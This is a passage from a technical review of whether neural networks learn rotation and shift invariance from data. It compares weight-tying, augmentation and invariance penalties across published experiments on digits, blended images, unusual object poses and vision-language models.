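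If a matrix B keeps the scores of all pairs of points the same under every small rotation, it must also keep them the same under large rotations, because a large rotation is a series of small ones. The same B acts on every point of every object. In the four-input example, by contrast, the weights that mattered for the new input had no effect during training.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues looked for signs of this in a network trained with 16 rotated copies of each object, and found that its attention patterns on new objects barely changed under rotation. The pattern can be exactly invariant even if B is not a multiple of the identity, because attention depends only on the differences between a point's scores.

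Success depended on both the architecture and the transformation. The accuracy of DeepSets, a simpler design that processes each point separately before combining them, fell almost to chance on larger shifts. The Transformers did worse on combinations of rotations, shifts and scaling than on one at a time, and they did worst on transformations that distort angles, even after training on many transformed copies.

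These results qualify the claim that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry. Rotating a set of points changes each point's coordinates by the same simple rule, which suits a layer that compares points by multiplying their coordinates. Rotating a photograph moves brightness values between pixels, and the vision transformer that Perin and Deny tested didn't generalise to the missing pose. Santos-Escriche and colleagues also transformed objects from every class during training, so their experiments didn't test whether the mechanism they found extends to a class that was never rotated in training. It might, because the mechanism doesn't depend on the class.

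## How learned invariance behaves when the inputs shift

To test whether learned invariance survives a change of inputs, Moskalev and colleagues gradually turned their test digits into clothes. The clothes came from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small black-and-white pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. They left out its last class so that both datasets had nine. On their poster, Moskalev and colleagues write the mixture as

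(1 − β) · MNIST + β · Fashion-MNIST.

The images are digits at β = 0, digits with a faint garment showing through at β = 0.2, and clothes at β = 1. The networks had trained only on digits. Besides the tied and augmented networks, a third kind trained with an invariance penalty, an extra term in the loss that grows with the difference between the logits for an image and those for its transformed copies.

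The augmented networks' distribution error rose quickly even when the blend contained little clothing, while the tied and penalised networks' error stayed low even under heavy blending. The proof already guarantees this for the tied networks, since it applies to any image, including a blend. The penalised networks had no such guarantee, so their result is more informative.

Moskalev and colleagues also plotted the share of accuracy each network retained, which is its accuracy on the blend divided by its accuracy on pure digits. The tied networks retained more than the augmented ones for both rotations and shifts, while the penalised networks did so only for shifts.

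### What accuracy means on a blended image

The accuracy curves are harder to interpret because Moskalev and colleagues don't say which label a blended image carries. If a 3 blended with a dress is still labelled "3", accuracy measures how well the network recognises a digit behind a distraction. That makes sense for small β, but at β = 1 the digit has vanished. If digits and clothes were paired at random, no classifier could then beat chance, about 11% with nine classes.

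They may instead have paired classes by number. Dresses are class 3 in Fashion-MNIST, so the label 3 would apply to both halves of a blend of a dress and a digit 3. But a network trained only on digits hasn't learned to label dresses as 3. Either way, the curves are meaningful only while the digit is still visible.

Dividing by the starting accuracy also hides a difference between the networks. On rotated digits, the augmented networks started at 94.0% and the penalised ones at 87.9%. If both retained 80% of their starting accuracy, they would classify 75.2% and 70.3% of the blends correctly.

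### Confidence can hide a lack of invariance

Blending may have raised the distribution error by lowering the augmented networks' confidence rather than by damaging their invariance. These networks already had a large logit error on pure digits, but their high confidence probably kept much of it from showing up in the KL divergence.

In the following two-class example, the wrong class always has a logit of 0. For a pure digit, the correct class has a logit of 12 for x and 6 for gx. Blending lowers both by the same amount.

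| Image | Correct-class logit for x | Correct-class logit for gx | Logit error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 12 | 6 | 18 | 0.002 |
| Light blend | 7 | 1 | 18 | 0.31 |
| Heavier blend | 4 | −2 | 18 | 2.0 |

The logit error is the same in every row, but the KL divergence grows about 800-fold, and in the last row rotating the image changes the predicted label. If the real networks behaved like this, their logits were never invariant, and the digits were so easy to classify that the distribution error stayed small anyway. A plot of the logit error against β would help distinguish this from a real loss of invariance, but Moskalev and colleagues plotted only the distribution error.

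Blending also makes the digit fainter. At β = 0.5 it has half its original strength, so some of the effect could come from low contrast rather than the unfamiliar shapes. Blending the digits with a blank image would test this.

The result is still just as strong a warning to users, because they would get different predictions for x and gx whatever the cause.

### Unfamiliar images and untrained networks

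Kvinge and colleagues tested ordinary and tied convolutional networks, which they had trained on rotated digits, on unfamiliar images. Some were digits that had been blurred, inverted in brightness, or given one of six levels of random noise. Others were characters from the Omniglot dataset and greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. For comparison, they also tested ordinary networks with random weights.

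The two versions of their measure, the G-EED, ranked the networks very differently.

| Network | Invariance of features before the final layer | Invariance of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | Highest | Middle |
| Ordinary, trained on rotated digits | Slightly lower | Lowest |
| Ordinary, untrained | Much lower | Highest by far |

Kvinge and colleagues suspect that the untrained networks' probabilities hardly changed because these networks respond weakly to any input. Suppose a two-class network gives logits of (0.05, 0) to an upright image and (−0.05, 0) to the same image on its side. The probabilities of the first class are 0.512 and 0.488, and the softmax G-EED is only 0.0003. But if the probabilities for two unrelated images also differ by about this much, the low G-EED reflects the network's weak response to all inputs rather than anything it has learned about rotation.

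The measure for features avoids the problem by dividing by M, the average distance between the features of different images. Kvinge and colleagues calculated M separately for each unfamiliar dataset. This matters because a network trained on digits might map all photographs to a small region of its feature space. Dividing by the value of M for digits would then make the network look invariant to rotations of photographs, even if it barely distinguished between different photographs.

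By this measure, training on rotated digits clearly helped on images unlike the training digits. The gap between the trained ordinary networks and the tied ones was small compared with the gap between trained and untrained networks. But as on rotated digits, switching to cosine similarity with a divisor reversed the ranking of the tied and ordinary networks.

In the trained ordinary networks, the channels after two convolutional blocks generally rotated with the image less faithfully on unfamiliar data than on MNIST. After five blocks the difference was negligible, but by then the channels had little equivariance even on MNIST.

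### Deteriorating rapidly and generalising mildly

Moskalev and colleagues conclude that learned invariance "deteriorates rapidly" under drift, while Kvinge and colleagues conclude that it "mildly generalizes". Both findings can be true. Suppose a trained network's features for rotations of a familiar digit lie 1 unit from their average, and its features for different digits lie 10 units apart. On unfamiliar images, the distance from the average rises to 3 units, while different images stay 10 apart. In an untrained network whose images are also 10 apart, the distance from the average is 9. The shift has tripled the trained network's distance, but it is still a third of the untrained network's.

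The experiments also differed in ways that could affect the result. The drift experiment used perceptrons instead of convolutional networks, and a few confident reversals can dominate its distribution error. The latent G-EED leaves out the final layer, and that layer can magnify small differences between features.

The two studies agree where they measured similar things. In both, the augmented networks' probabilities were less invariant on shifted data than the tied networks' probabilities. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that a tied architecture may be safer when invariance is critical and unfamiliar data is likely.

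*Domain Generalization in Robust Invariant Representation* (2023) examines whether representations that are invariant in one domain stay invariant in unseen domains, and reports that they were robust to the shift. This finding, like the more favourable half of Kvinge and colleagues' results, concerns internal representations, so it doesn't guarantee stable predictions.

### Learning to ignore position on one dataset and using it on another

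The evidence that learned invariance transfers between datasets is stronger for changes of position. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested whether a network that had learned to recognise an object in one place could recognise it everywhere else.

They placed small images on a larger black canvas, 224 pixels wide. Each network learned to classify a dataset with every item at the left edge, reaching at least 95% accuracy there, and was then tested on the same items all over the canvas. Among the networks that started from random weights, only DenseNet-121 reached high accuracy on most datasets in this test. AlexNet and VGG16, two older convolutional designs, fell to chance. As in Perin and Deny's experiments with shifted digits, convolution alone wasn't enough to ensure accuracy at new positions.

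Pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy at new positions for every network. On a dataset of 26 handwritten letters, where chance was 3.8%, VGG16 averaged 84% across the canvas with pretraining and 5% without it. Biscione and Bowers suspected that pretraining helped because the random crops used in ImageNet training show objects in many positions. To test this, they pretrained networks on much simpler datasets, such as digits or clothes, with the items scattered across the canvas.

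They then measured the invariance of the features just before the output:

I = (T − U) / (1 − U),

where T is the average cosine similarity between the features of an item at two positions, and U is the similarity between different items. If T is 0.95 and U is 0.90, I is 0.5. If a network gives nearly the same features to everything, T and U might both be 0.99, and I is 0. The divisor M in the latent G-EED guards against insensitivity in much the same way.

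Before training, the invariance measure I was almost always below 0.2. After pretraining, it was close to 1 on the pretraining dataset and averaged 0.83 on unseen datasets. This is good evidence that a network can learn invariance from one kind of object and keep most of it on another. The drift experiment also included shifts and moved from digits to clothes, but its augmented perceptrons did badly. The shared filters of convolutional networks may explain much of the difference, but they don't help in the same way with rotation.

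Further training could undo this invariance, though it would not undo exact weight-tying. Biscione and Bowers pretrained networks on pictures of three-dimensional objects placed all over the canvas, then continued training on the same objects at the left edge only. Accuracy across the whole canvas fell from at least 95% to about 80%. They attribute this to catastrophic interference, in which new training overwrites weights that the earlier skill depended on.

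The range of positions in the pretraining data also mattered. In one experiment, Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and showed a different pair of letters in each. The network recognised each letter only in its own area. In another, the letters T to Z appeared only in the upper right and A to S only elsewhere, and the network failed to recognise A to S in the upper right. This makes sense if the network used position as a clue, since only T to Z had appeared there during training.

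Even when a network saw some letters in every position during training, it did not become fully invariant to the position of letters it saw only in the upper right. Perin and Deny found a similar result when some rotations were missing from training. Transfer to a new dataset worked best when every class in the original dataset had appeared in every position.

An architecture that should ignore position doesn't always do so. Averaging each feature map over all positions gave VGG16 about 98% accuracy across the canvas without pretraining, but ResNet-50 has the same averaging step and did poorly. Its errors formed a checkerboard pattern. Biscione and Bowers tentatively link this pattern to striding (skipping positions when applying a filter), which can cause aliasing.

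### Objects in unusual poses

In practice, a vision system is more likely to encounter an object in an unusual pose, such as an overturned bus, than an image that blends a digit with a dress. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) rendered 17 three-dimensional objects, including a tank, a park bench and a fire engine, at many angles and against different backgrounds. They chose objects that a standard network recognised over 90% of the time when nearly upright. They tested 38 image classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained on pairs of images and captions.

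Every network did worse on the unusual poses, with accuracy dropping by 14.5% to 45.5% (29.5% on average). Architecture and training objective made little difference, but networks trained on very large datasets did better. The best was a version of EfficientNet, a convolutional network, trained on 300 million images with a method called Noisy Student, though it still confused a tank turned by 90 degrees with a shield.

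Noisy Student training also included rotated images, which makes this network a useful test of what augmentation teaches. Abbas and Deny compared three kinds of rotation:

- rotating the entire picture, including the background;
- rotating the object in the plane of the picture while the background stays upright;
- turning the object in three dimensions, which can hide some of its surfaces and reveal others.

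The Noisy Student networks were very robust when the whole picture rotated, as it had in their training. They were less robust when only the object rotated, although the object looked the same in both cases. Their invariance to picture rotation therefore only partly transferred to object rotation. The networks weren't trained for this comparison, so other parts of their training may have contributed to the difference.

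Weight-tying wouldn't make a network invariant to three-dimensional rotation. A photograph of the front of a bus doesn't show its underside, so the photograph alone doesn't determine how the bus would look when turned. This means there is no group action on images to build into the network. Any invariance to such turns has to come at least partly from knowledge of what objects look like from other sides.

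Combining changes lowered accuracy further. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects about all three axes and also resized them, accuracy fell by between 24.5% and 78.2% compared with the usual poses. For most networks, accuracy under both changes was close to the product of the accuracies under each one alone. For example, a network that gets 80% right under rotation and 90% right under resizing would be expected to get about 72% right under both. Testing each change alone can therefore make a network look more reliable than it will be when several things change at once.

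The drop was much smaller on real images. On frames from videos that people took while walking around everyday objects, the networks' accuracy was 5.2% lower on average than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, and four networks did almost equally well on both. Abbas and Deny point out that the people filming may not have captured the strangest angles. The synthetic test is better at showing where networks fail than how often they would fail in everyday use.

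### People and vision-language models

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects without backgrounds and asked networks and people to choose between two labels for each image. The 24 human participants saw images either for as long as they liked or for a fraction of a second before a flickering pattern interrupted further visual processing.

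The networks were five image classifiers (SWAG, BEiT, ConvNext, SWIN and ViT) and seven vision-language models. Chance accuracy was 50%.

| Viewer | Upright (%) | Unusual pose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
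| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

The choice of images put the networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues chose almost half of the unusual poses because the Noisy Student network got them wrong, and used its wrong answer as the alternative label. They left that network out of the comparison, but other networks tend to make similar mistakes. The gap was smaller on the poses that Noisy Student had classified correctly, where the five classifiers averaged 80.0% and people were still close to 100%.

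Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, perhaps partly because any answer other than the two labels counted as wrong. All seven vision-language models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to what current models can do. The two Gemini models already come close to human accuracy on this test, but we can't tell from their scores how they do it or how many unusual poses were in their training data.

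With unlimited time, people took about two seconds per image. Limiting them to 40 milliseconds sharply reduced their accuracy on unusual poses, but had much less effect on upright objects. Ollikka and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Jolicoeur, in which people took longer to name a sketch the further it was turned from upright. Human answers can therefore be invariant even though the process behind them isn't. Human vision might also fail the strictest definition of "genuine" invariance, which requires the same basis for the decision in every orientation.

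People limited to 40 milliseconds of viewing time scored about as well as the five classifiers but made different mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues' examples suggest that the classifiers relied on details and the people on overall structure. For instance, all five classifiers called a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches.

### Recognising a rotated image and reporting its rotation

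More recent tests of vision-language models measure several different abilities involving rotation. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify how an image has been rotated. An exactly rotation-invariant network could not do this, because its output is the same at every angle. A model that fails such a test may still recognise rotated objects well. To both recognise objects and identify their rotation, a model needs features that encode orientation, as equivariant features do.

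*Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) is closer to a test of invariance. The Gemma-3 model received the same images at angles including 45, 90 and 180 degrees, and people assessed its answers. In one example, the model described a different scene after the image was rotated. This shows that such failures happen, but not how common they are.

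*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tests a third ability: predicting what an image will look like after a 180-degree rotation. It uses images whose interpretation can change upside down, as when an M becomes a W. Many models could read the text in both the original and the rotated image, but their accuracy fell almost to zero when they saw only the original and had to predict the rotated result. Recognising an image before and after a transformation evidently doesn't require a usable model of the transformation. Invariance would be the wrong goal for these images because the correct reading depends on the orientation.

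### Whether invariance predicts accuracy after a shift

Invariance can be measured without labels, so it could serve as a proxy for accuracy on shifted data if more invariant networks were reliably more accurate there. In 2022, Deng, Gould and Zheng proposed a measure for this purpose called effective invariance. If a network predicts the same class for an image and its transformed copy, with confidences p and q, the score is √(pq); otherwise it is 0. Using rotations and conversion to greyscale, they found a strong linear relationship between this score and accuracy across many models, on both familiar and shifted datasets.

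Effective invariance gives a low score to an untrained network that is invariant only because its outputs barely vary. With nine classes, such a network might have a confidence of about 0.12 in every orientation, so it would score about 0.12 at best, even though its softmax G-EED is nearly perfect. But the score also rises with confidence alone, so a network that predicts "3" with 99% confidence for every image scores 0.99. The correlation describes networks trained to classify well, and it needn't hold for a network that reached low invariance error in some other way.

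Low invariance error doesn't guarantee accuracy. The tied networks in the drift experiment have zero invariance error at every β, but their accuracy can't stay at 94.6% once the digits have disappeared. A sudden rise in invariance error on incoming images is still a useful warning.

Accuracy on familiar data may be a better predictor. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on shifted data, an effect known as accuracy on the line. Moskalev and colleagues suggest that this explains why the penalised networks, which started 6.1 percentage points lower, didn't retain more accuracy under rotation than the augmented ones.

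This can't be the whole explanation, because for shifts the penalised networks also started lower, by 3.1 points, yet retained more accuracy than the augmented networks. Perhaps invariance helped in both cases but could only make up for the smaller deficit, though this is only a guess based on two groups of transformations and one kind of drift.

The pose experiments also show that accuracy on ImageNet only imperfectly predicts accuracy on unusual poses. Of the 38 networks Abbas and Deny tested, a SWAG model was the most accurate on ImageNet, at 88.55%. It had trained on 3.6 billion images, twelve times as many as the Noisy Student network, but the Noisy Student network did better on unusual poses. Abbas and Deny suggest that augmentation may be one reason, since SWAG's training used only crops and mirror images, while Noisy Student's also included rotations and shears.

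## Penalising non-invariance during training, and what it costs

Augmentation rewards a network for labelling every turned copy correctly, but never compares its outputs for different copies. An invariance penalty adds that comparison to the training loss. The penalised networks of Moskalev and colleagues minimised

L(f) + ν I(f),

where L is the classification loss, I is an invariance error and ν is a weight that sets how much the error counts. They used the logit error for I, because it gave better invariance and accuracy than the other versions they tried. These networks trained on transformed images too, so the penalty was the only addition.

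They adjusted ν until the saliency similarity reached at least 0.95. The logit error fell from 98.6 to 0.02 for rotations and from 50.8 to 0.01 for shifts. The KL divergence is at most half the logit error, so it averaged at most 0.01 in both cases. But accuracy also fell, from 96.2% to 93.1% for shifts and from 94.0% to 87.9% for rotations, where the number of mistakes doubled.

The tied networks were perfectly invariant and slightly more accurate than the augmented ones, so invariance doesn't have to reduce accuracy this much. Part of the difference may be due to size. A tied first layer with 128 filters applies each one in four orientations, so it computes 512 responses before pooling. A free network with 128 units in its first layer may be unable to reproduce them all.

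The saliency target may also have increased the loss of accuracy. A logit error of 0.02 means that a rotation moves the logits by a distance of about 0.2, compared with 14 in the augmented networks. A weaker penalty might have kept that distance to 1, which would rarely change a label, while reducing accuracy less. Two outputs can nearly agree while their gradients differ, so meeting a target for saliency maps can require a much stronger penalty than keeping outputs stable. Plotting accuracy against logit error for a range of penalty weights would show how much of the accuracy loss was avoidable.

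### Spectral decay in a linear network

Another explanation, from Moskalev and colleagues, is that the network becomes invariant to the group by responding less to every change in its input, which they call spectral decay. Their theoretical argument concerns a linear network, f(x) = Wx, trained only to reduce the logit error for one image x and one transformation g.

1. Let ε = x − gx. The logit error is ½‖Wε‖², and its gradient with respect to W is Wεεᵀ.
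2. With infinitely small training steps, gradient descent becomes gradient flow, dW/dt = −Wεεᵀ.
3. The solution is W(t) = W(0) exp(−εεᵀt).
4. The matrix exp(−εεᵀt) multiplies the component of an input along ε by e^(−t‖ε‖²) and leaves everything perpendicular to ε alone. It never lengthens an input, so the largest singular value of W, which is the most that W can stretch any input, can't rise above its starting value.

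The fourth step also gives the exact limit, which is more informative than the bound:

W(∞) = W(0)(I − εεᵀ/‖ε‖²), where I is the identity matrix.

Training removes only the component of W along x − gx. Suppose W = (3, 1), g swaps the two inputs and x = (1, 0). Then x − gx = (1, −1), and training changes W to (2, 2). The length of W, which is its only singular value, falls from 3.16 to 2.83. The response to (1, −1) falls from 2 to 0, as invariance requires. The response to (1, 1), which the swap doesn't change, stays at 4.

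With many images, training removes from W every direction in which some training image differs from its transformed copy. The digit images have 1,296 pixels, which quarter-turns divide into 324 sets of four. A linear function that ignores quarter-turns must give all four pixels in a set the same weight, so it responds to only 324 of the 1,296 independent directions. If W starts with random entries, it loses about half its length in becoming invariant to quarter-turns.

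A tied linear network has exactly the same restriction on its sensitivity, so the linear argument can't explain why penalised networks were less accurate than tied ones.

It also leaves out the classification loss, which can increase the largest singular value. Suppose the correct output in the swap example is 5(x₁ + x₂). Training on both losses moves W from (3, 1) to (5, 5). The network becomes perfectly invariant, but its largest singular value more than doubles, from 3.16 to 7.07. Moskalev and colleagues' proposition is correct, but it limits only the largest singular value, and only when the penalty is the sole loss. It doesn't show that learning an invariance makes a network less sensitive in general.

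Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, include the task loss. They study linear networks with a narrow middle layer, trained on squared error, and put the penalty on the weights:

λ‖W(I − g)‖²,

where λ is the weight of the penalty and g is a transformation that generates the group. The term is zero only if W is invariant on every possible input. As λ grows, the best penalised solution moves continuously towards the best tied one, though it is not exactly invariant at any finite λ. Training on all the transformed copies has the same best solution as tying if the transformations preserve distances.

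They checked this on 1,000 small digit images under quarter-turns, again excluding the digit 9. With augmentation, the non-invariant part of W first grew and then shrank towards zero. Late in training, augmentation, tying and the penalty with a suitable weight all performed similarly.

In this setting, neither method has to lose accuracy to match tying. The theory assumes that the training inputs span every direction, an assumption that fails when some pixels are always blank. Duan and Montúfar also caution that the three solutions generally differ for more complicated networks or other losses. In their experiments, more expressive models had more trouble learning invariance from data.

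### Sensitivity in the trained networks

The claim of a general loss of sensitivity therefore rests on measurements. Moskalev and colleagues computed the Jacobian of their nonlinear networks, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. Its largest singular value is the fastest rate at which the logits can change when the image changes slightly.

They tried three penalties: the KL divergence, the logit error, and the logit error divided by the squared size of the logits. They again raised each penalty's weight until the saliency similarity reached 0.95. All three made the largest singular value considerably smaller than in networks trained only with augmentation, for both rotations and shifts, but they also lowered accuracy.

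A network could reduce both the plain logit error and its Jacobian just by shrinking its outputs. The third penalty, the divided one, is the most informative because it doesn't reward such shrinking, and sensitivity still fell.

Even so, the largest singular value measures sensitivity only in the most sensitive direction. In the augmented networks, that direction may have been one that separates an image from its rotated copy, and an invariant network has to stop responding to it. Showing that penalised networks respond less to everything would require measuring their response to other changes, such as replacing one digit with another. Tied networks would be a useful control. If their Jacobians were just as small, the loss of sensitivity would be part of being invariant and wouldn't explain the lower accuracy.

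The saliency target complicates this measurement too, because choosing a weight that makes the saliency maps match may also favour smoother networks. Networks with steep, irregular gradients are less likely to have matching maps.

### Invariant or insensitive under shift?

As the test images gradually changed from digits to clothes, the penalised networks' distribution error stayed low. Moskalev and colleagues take this to mean that penalised invariance holds reliably under shift, as tied invariance does, but weak network responses could also keep the error low.

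In the earlier example of a heavily blended image, rotation changes the correct class's logit from 4 to −2, and the KL divergence is 2.0. Suppose a second network has the same logits divided by ten, so that rotation changes the correct class's logit from 0.4 to −0.2. Its KL divergence is only 0.04, so it looks far more invariant on a plot of distribution error, even though rotation still changes its predicted label.

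There is also a reason to doubt that the penalty taught the networks invariance on clothes. In the four-input example, where training never used inputs 3 and 4, the logit error on training inputs is

½(w₁ − w₂)²(x₁ − x₂)².

This contains neither w₃ nor w₄, so no value of ν changes them. After training, the new input still gives 3.3 and its swapped copy 2.5. The penalty of Duan and Montúfar, however, acts on the weights directly and would pull w₃ and w₄ together. If it acted alone on those two weights, both would become −0.1, and the input and its swapped copy would both give 2.9.

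Digits leave the edges of the picture mostly blank, while clothes often fill the frame. So with or without a penalty, some first-layer weights may have had little training before the network was given images of clothes. Later layers could still suppress the differences those weights let through, perhaps because they had learned to suppress the effects of rotation in general or because they responded weakly to everything.

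One could help decide between these explanations by dividing, for each degree of blending, the average of ‖f(x) − f(gx)‖² by the average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖², where x and x′ are different blended images. The divisor, like the one in the latent G-EED, keeps weak responses alone from lowering the ratio. If the ratio stayed near zero as the clothes appeared, the network would still be distinguishing images while ignoring rotation.

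A second control would be to train an augmented network with strong weight decay, which penalises all large weights, until its Jacobian was as small as the penalised network's. If its distribution error also stayed low on clothes, the invariance penalty would explain little of the effect. Without such a test, the fact that error stays low under shift is weak evidence that the network learns a symmetry from the penalty.

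### Penalties that did not lower accuracy

In *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance* (2019), Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for non-invariance. Each training batch contained several copies of each of its images, altered by geometric distortions and changes in contrast and brightness. At each layer, the penalty was the average squared difference between the features of copies of the same image, divided by the average over all pairs in the batch. Because of this division, the network could not lower the penalty just by making its features uniformly less sensitive to the input.

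Because of this divisor, shrinking all the features doesn't lower the penalty, so the network has to bring copies of one image closer together relative to other images. The layer penalties had a combined weight of 0.1, compared with 0.9 for the classification loss, and later layers counted more than earlier ones.

With the penalty, features became more invariant at each successive layer except the last, whereas without it they were no more invariant than the raw pixels, despite the augmentation. The penalty made training take about 10% longer. Accuracy was 92.2% with the penalty and 91.5% without it, which Hernández-García and colleagues reasonably call similar.

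Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, found small gains with a penalty without such a divisor. They averaged the KL divergence between the predictions for every pair of altered copies and added this average to the loss with a weight of 1.

| Source | Task | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
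| Moskalev and colleagues | Rotated digits | 94.0 | 87.9 |
| Moskalev and colleagues | Shifted digits | 96.2 | 93.1 |
| Hernández-García and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| Botev and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| Botev and colleagues | ImageNet, NF-ResNet-101 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| Botev and colleagues | ImageNet, NFNet-F0 | 81.3 | 81.9 |

The 0.9-point gain on CIFAR-100 is much larger than the spread of 0.1 across five runs. The ImageNet results come from single runs, but they are in the same direction. The penalty also made the predictions more invariant in these experiments.

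The penalty's weight probably explains much of the disagreement with the digit results. When Botev and colleagues increased it, accuracy rose at first, stayed fairly level for weights around 1, and fell at very large weights. They chose a weight that worked well for classification, while Moskalev and colleagues raised theirs until the saliency maps matched. The form of the penalty matters less, since a KL penalty also lowered accuracy on digits when its weight was chosen to meet the saliency target.

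Random crops and mirror images also change a photograph less than a quarter-turn changes a digit, and convolutional networks already share weights across positions. None of these successes shows that a free network can reach a logit error near zero on quarter-turns without losing accuracy.

### Controlling how much symmetry the network has

Some tasks are only partly symmetric, so the best penalty weight may be neither zero nor very large. *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (Elhag, Rusch and colleagues, 2024) describes training ordinary networks to predict motion in three dimensions, where rotating the input should rotate the prediction. The extra loss compares the prediction for a rotated input, f(gx), with the rotated label, gy, and its weight can stay fixed or adapt during training.

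This method is closer to augmentation with an adjustable weight than to a pure symmetry penalty. Later work describes it as comparing f(gx) with g f(x), but Elhag and colleagues' formula uses the label. A network can't satisfy the extra loss by ignoring its input, because a wrong prediction raises the loss even if it transforms exactly as the input does.

On simulated particles, whose physics is fully symmetric, increasing the weight of the penalty reduced both the equivariance error and the prediction error, including on inputs outside the training distribution. On recordings of people walking and running, an intermediate weight worked best. Gravity makes the vertical direction different from the others, so a network shouldn't treat all rotations alike. For walking, the squared error (times 100) was 4.95 with the penalty, 5.21 for the same network without it, and 10.06 for a network with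 full rotational symmetry built in.

The best penalty weight also varied between molecules when Elhag and colleagues predicted molecular motion. Their method beat a network with built-in symmetry on six of eight molecules. But a good score on the data doesn't limit the error on other inputs, and the method doesn't guarantee a particular degree of symmetry after training.

Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, start from tied layers and temporarily loosen them. Each layer computes

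f_eq(x) + γ f_free(x),

where f_eq has the symmetry built in, f_free doesn't, and γ controls how much the free part contributes. Training starts with γ = 1. A second number, the multiplier, grows for as long as γ stays positive and pushes it back towards zero. If the symmetry suits the task, γ settles near zero, and the free part can be removed to leave an exactly equivariant network. If γ keeps oscillating instead, the data may not have the full symmetry, and a second version of the method lets the layer keep some of its free part.

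On ModelNet40, a collection of 3D shapes, a network whose free part was removed after training reached 84.0% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for one that was tied throughout. Averaged over classes, the gain was 2.8 points, but accuracy varied by more than 2 points between runs. On the running recordings, the version that kept some freedom reduced the squared error (times 100) from 35.3 to 23.8.

*Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation* (2024) had already used a similar idea, reducing the free part on a fixed schedule and adding a penalty to keep it small. Manolache and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on the schedule.

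Their own method also comes with a guarantee for every input, which a penalty on training outputs lacks. If B limits how much the free parts and the transformations can enlarge an input, M limits how steep the parts of each layer are, and γ is the largest contribution in any of L layers, the equivariance error is at most

2γ(M + Cγ)^(L−1) L B²‖x‖, where C is the larger of B and 1.

The bound is zero when γ is zero, but it can be loose otherwise. With five layers, B = 1 and γ = 0.01, it allows an error of 1.6 times the size of the input when M = 2, but only about 0.1 times when M = 1. A small γ therefore does not guarantee a small error in a deep network with steep layers.

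Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, restrict the weights of already trained networks. For an invariant linear layer, the method ranks the directions in weight space by how quickly the transformation changes them, and removes those whose rate of change is above a cut-off b. A cut-off just above zero keeps only the directions that the transformation leaves unchanged. In the swap example, this would turn (3, 1) into (2, 2), as gradient flow did, but without training images.

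They measure the remaining error as

‖F(gx) − gF(x)‖ / (‖J(x)‖ ‖x‖),

where J(x) is the Jacobian of F at x. Dividing by the Jacobian means that a network gets no credit for weak responses. They prove a limit on this ratio for a layer that holds for all inputs.

For rotations by any angle, the ratio for an invariant layer with one output is at most πb plus an approximation error. Rotation preserves the length of x, so the ratio can never exceed 2, and the limit is useful only if b is below about 0.64. On an idealised image with no pixel grid, the slowest-changing patterns that rotation affects have a value of 1 on the scale that b uses, so a cut-off of 0.64 would remove every pattern that rotation affects and make the layer exactly invariant. The limit is therefore of little use for layers that are partly invariant to full rotations, though their measured error may still be small. Rahman and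 colleagues report that their method improved accuracy on ImageNet while reducing equivariance error.

### Too much invariance

An invariance penalty measures how much a network responds to changes it should ignore, but not whether the network has also stopped responding to changes that matter. Jacobsen and co-authors argued in 2018 that ordinary image classifiers already have this problem, because one can alter an image so that a person sees a different class while the network's output stays the same. A penalty that reduces sensitivity in general could make this worse, and the penalty term would still decrease.

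Invariance can also make a network too sensitive to small changes in its input. In 2021, Singla and co-authors showed that invariance to shifts can leave a classifier more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a mistake.

A dot on a grey background shows how this can happen. Let grey be 0, and suppose a linear classifier has to output 1 for an image with one white pixel of value 1, and −1 for an image with one black pixel of value −1. If the dot is always in the same place, the classifier needs a weight of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Changing its answer then requires changing that pixel by more than 1.

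To ignore cyclic shifts in every direction, the classifier must give all 1,296 pixels the same weight, which here has to be 1. Darkening every pixel by slightly more than 1/1,296 is now enough to change the answer for a white dot. This change has a length of about 1/36 and would be invisible. The largest singular value has risen from 1 to 36, so here invariance has the opposite effect to spectral decay.

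A nonlinear classifier can avoid most of this weakness. Adding the largest and smallest pixel values also gives 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black one, wherever the dot is. Changing that answer takes a change of length about 0.71, such as darkening the white pixel and one grey pixel by slightly more than 0.5 each. But Singla and co-authors found that shift invariance reduced adversarial robustness in realistic networks trained on real images, so anyone who makes a network more invariant should test its adversarial robustness separately.

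## Averaging over transformations or over trained networks

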